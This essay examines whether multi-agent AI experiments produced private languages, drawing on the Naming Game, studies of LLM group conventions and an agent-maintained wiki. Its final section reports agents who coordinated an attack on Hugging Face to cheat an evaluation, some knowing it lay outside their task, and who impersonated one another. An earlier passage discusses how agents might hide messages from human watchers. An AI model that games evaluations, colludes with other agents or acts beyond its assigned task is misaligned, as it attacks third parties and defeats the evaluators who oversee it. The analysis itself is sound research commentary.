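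Tony Thorne, who directs a slang archive at King's College London, compared the transcripts to *Finnegans Wake* and found that they mixed poetic language, technical language and standard metaphor. Baronchelli likewise writes that some messages were compressed, while others relied on shared metaphors or used technical jargon with no clear referent. Jargon that refers to nothing isn't a private language as defined here, because the definition requires agents to use a code successfully. The four main readings therefore need different tests.

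| Reading | Evidence so far | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation to a need for brevity | Some expressions save words, others add them | The same world with and without a charge for each word |
| Failure to ask for legibility | Many messages were unreadable to the researchers | The same world with a penalty for messages that an outsider can't paraphrase |
| Jargon like that of a human group | Several expressions had stable local meanings | People doing similar jobs for 16 days, with outsiders reading their messages |
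| Stylistic drift | Metaphors that are longer than plain English, and jargon with no clear referent | A single agent working alone with its own notes for 16 days |

The last control, running an agent alone, is easy to run and could be decisive. An agent with no other agents to communicate with has no need for a shared code. If its notes also filled up with mentions of valves and cold hands, the style would be something the model does in any long task.

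A further test would show whether the undeciphered phrases meant anything to the agents. The experimenter saves the state of the world when an agent receives one, then asks several copies of that agent, with identical memories, to put the phrase in plain English. If the copies agree, the experimenter restarts the world from the saved state with their paraphrase in place of the original. If the agents then behave as before, the phrase had a recoverable meaning. If each copy gives a different answer, the phrase probably meant nothing.

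The expressions with known meanings seem best explained as jargon. The second run gave the agents a reputation system, and SmarterArticles suggests that agents with a reputation to lose have more reason to develop a vocabulary for trust. "Name-first", "cold read" and the ledger all fit that explanation. The ornate sentences are more plausibly drift. The run also included an attention market, so agents may have earned something when their vivid phrases were noticed. Those phrases would then be partly a response to the environment's incentives, and the public configuration files are the first place to check for this.

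Baronchelli writes that nobody has shown that the agents invented an entirely new language or deliberately hid their conversations. The headline that agents invented a language "to shut humans out" therefore adds a motive that these results don't support. Unlike these results, evidence of hiding might, for example, show messages becoming harder to read after the agents learned people were watching, and clearer again once they believed the watching had stopped.

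### How a phrase spreads when nobody rewards it

Emergence neither told its agents to coin expressions nor rewarded them for it, according to Baronchelli. The spread of a phrase still doesn't need a special explanation. Baronchelli has worked for two decades on the Naming Game, a model of how a group comes to share a name for something without a leader. In the version from 2006, two agents at a time meet and follow simple rules:

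1. The speaker says one of the names it knows for an object, or invents one if it knows none.
2. If the listener doesn't know that name, it adds the name to its list.
3. If the listener does know it, both agents forget every other name.

Suppose one agent knows the names "glim" and "tok" and another knows only "tok". If the first says "tok", it drops "glim" for good. If it says "glim", the second agent learns that name and knows both. Over many meetings, one name can replace all the others in the group, and early luck helps decide which. A phrase that agents have repeated 5,000 times need not be better than the alternatives, or even useful.

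Baronchelli and Damon Centola found a similar process in people in 2015. They asked pairs of volunteers to name the same face and paid them when their names matched. When any two volunteers could be paired, one name spread to the whole group, while more restricted networks could keep several local names. In a 2025 study, groups of language models also settled on shared conventions. In *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, the university's announcement of that study, Quadir adds that the groups' conventions were prone to tipping points.

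The 2025 study also found that a group could develop a bias that its members did not have individually. Suppose, as an invented example, that each agent alone picks name A or name B with equal probability. After a mismatch, an agent that said B switches 40% of the time, but an agent that said A switches only 20% of the time. Testing one agent's first choice would reveal no bias. But each mismatch involves one agent of each kind, so it adds 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 users of A on average, and the group drifts towards A. An investigator who tests a single copy of a model can therefore miss the cause of a group's dialect.

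Sometimes the memory that sustains a convention is stored outside the agents. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Albore and Garcia, 2026) examines thousands of agents that began using a small public wiki in June 2026 to help one another pass a timed test, though nobody had asked them to cooperate. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so the convention persisted through the wiki. An investigator who wanted to end it would have had to wipe the wiki, because wiping the agents' memories would have had no effect.

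The wiki's complete record is public and shows what each agent could see before it wrote. De Marzo and colleagues used it to follow the agents' decisions about where to write and what to call themselves, and concluded that copying explains the collective behaviour. Emergence's transcripts could support the same analysis if they record what each agent had read. If agents mostly adopted "cold read" soon after seeing it, whether or not they had a dispute to settle, copying would explain its spread better than usefulness would.

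### When the words are readable and the plan is not acceptable

A shared vocabulary can help agents do something nobody authorised even when it is easy to read. Baronchelli describes an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood into agents that found a shared message board during OpenAI's evaluations. The agents developed conventions for identifying themselves, sharing files and managing common resources. Words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" came to affect what agents did, and some agents began signing their messages cryptographically after others impersonated them.

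One project the agents coordinated was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat an evaluation. The investigators found that some agents recognised the attack as wrong and outside their assigned task but joined because helping the group seemed useful. According to Baronchelli, the conventions helped the agents organise the attack but did not cause it.

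The conventions and the attack should be judged separately. Marking a shared file "HOLD" is a sensible way to coordinate, and the word keeps roughly its English meaning. The attack was task gaming on a large scale. A penalty for unreadable messages would have done little to prevent it, because the agents could have planned the same attack in plain English and would still have had an incentive to cheat.
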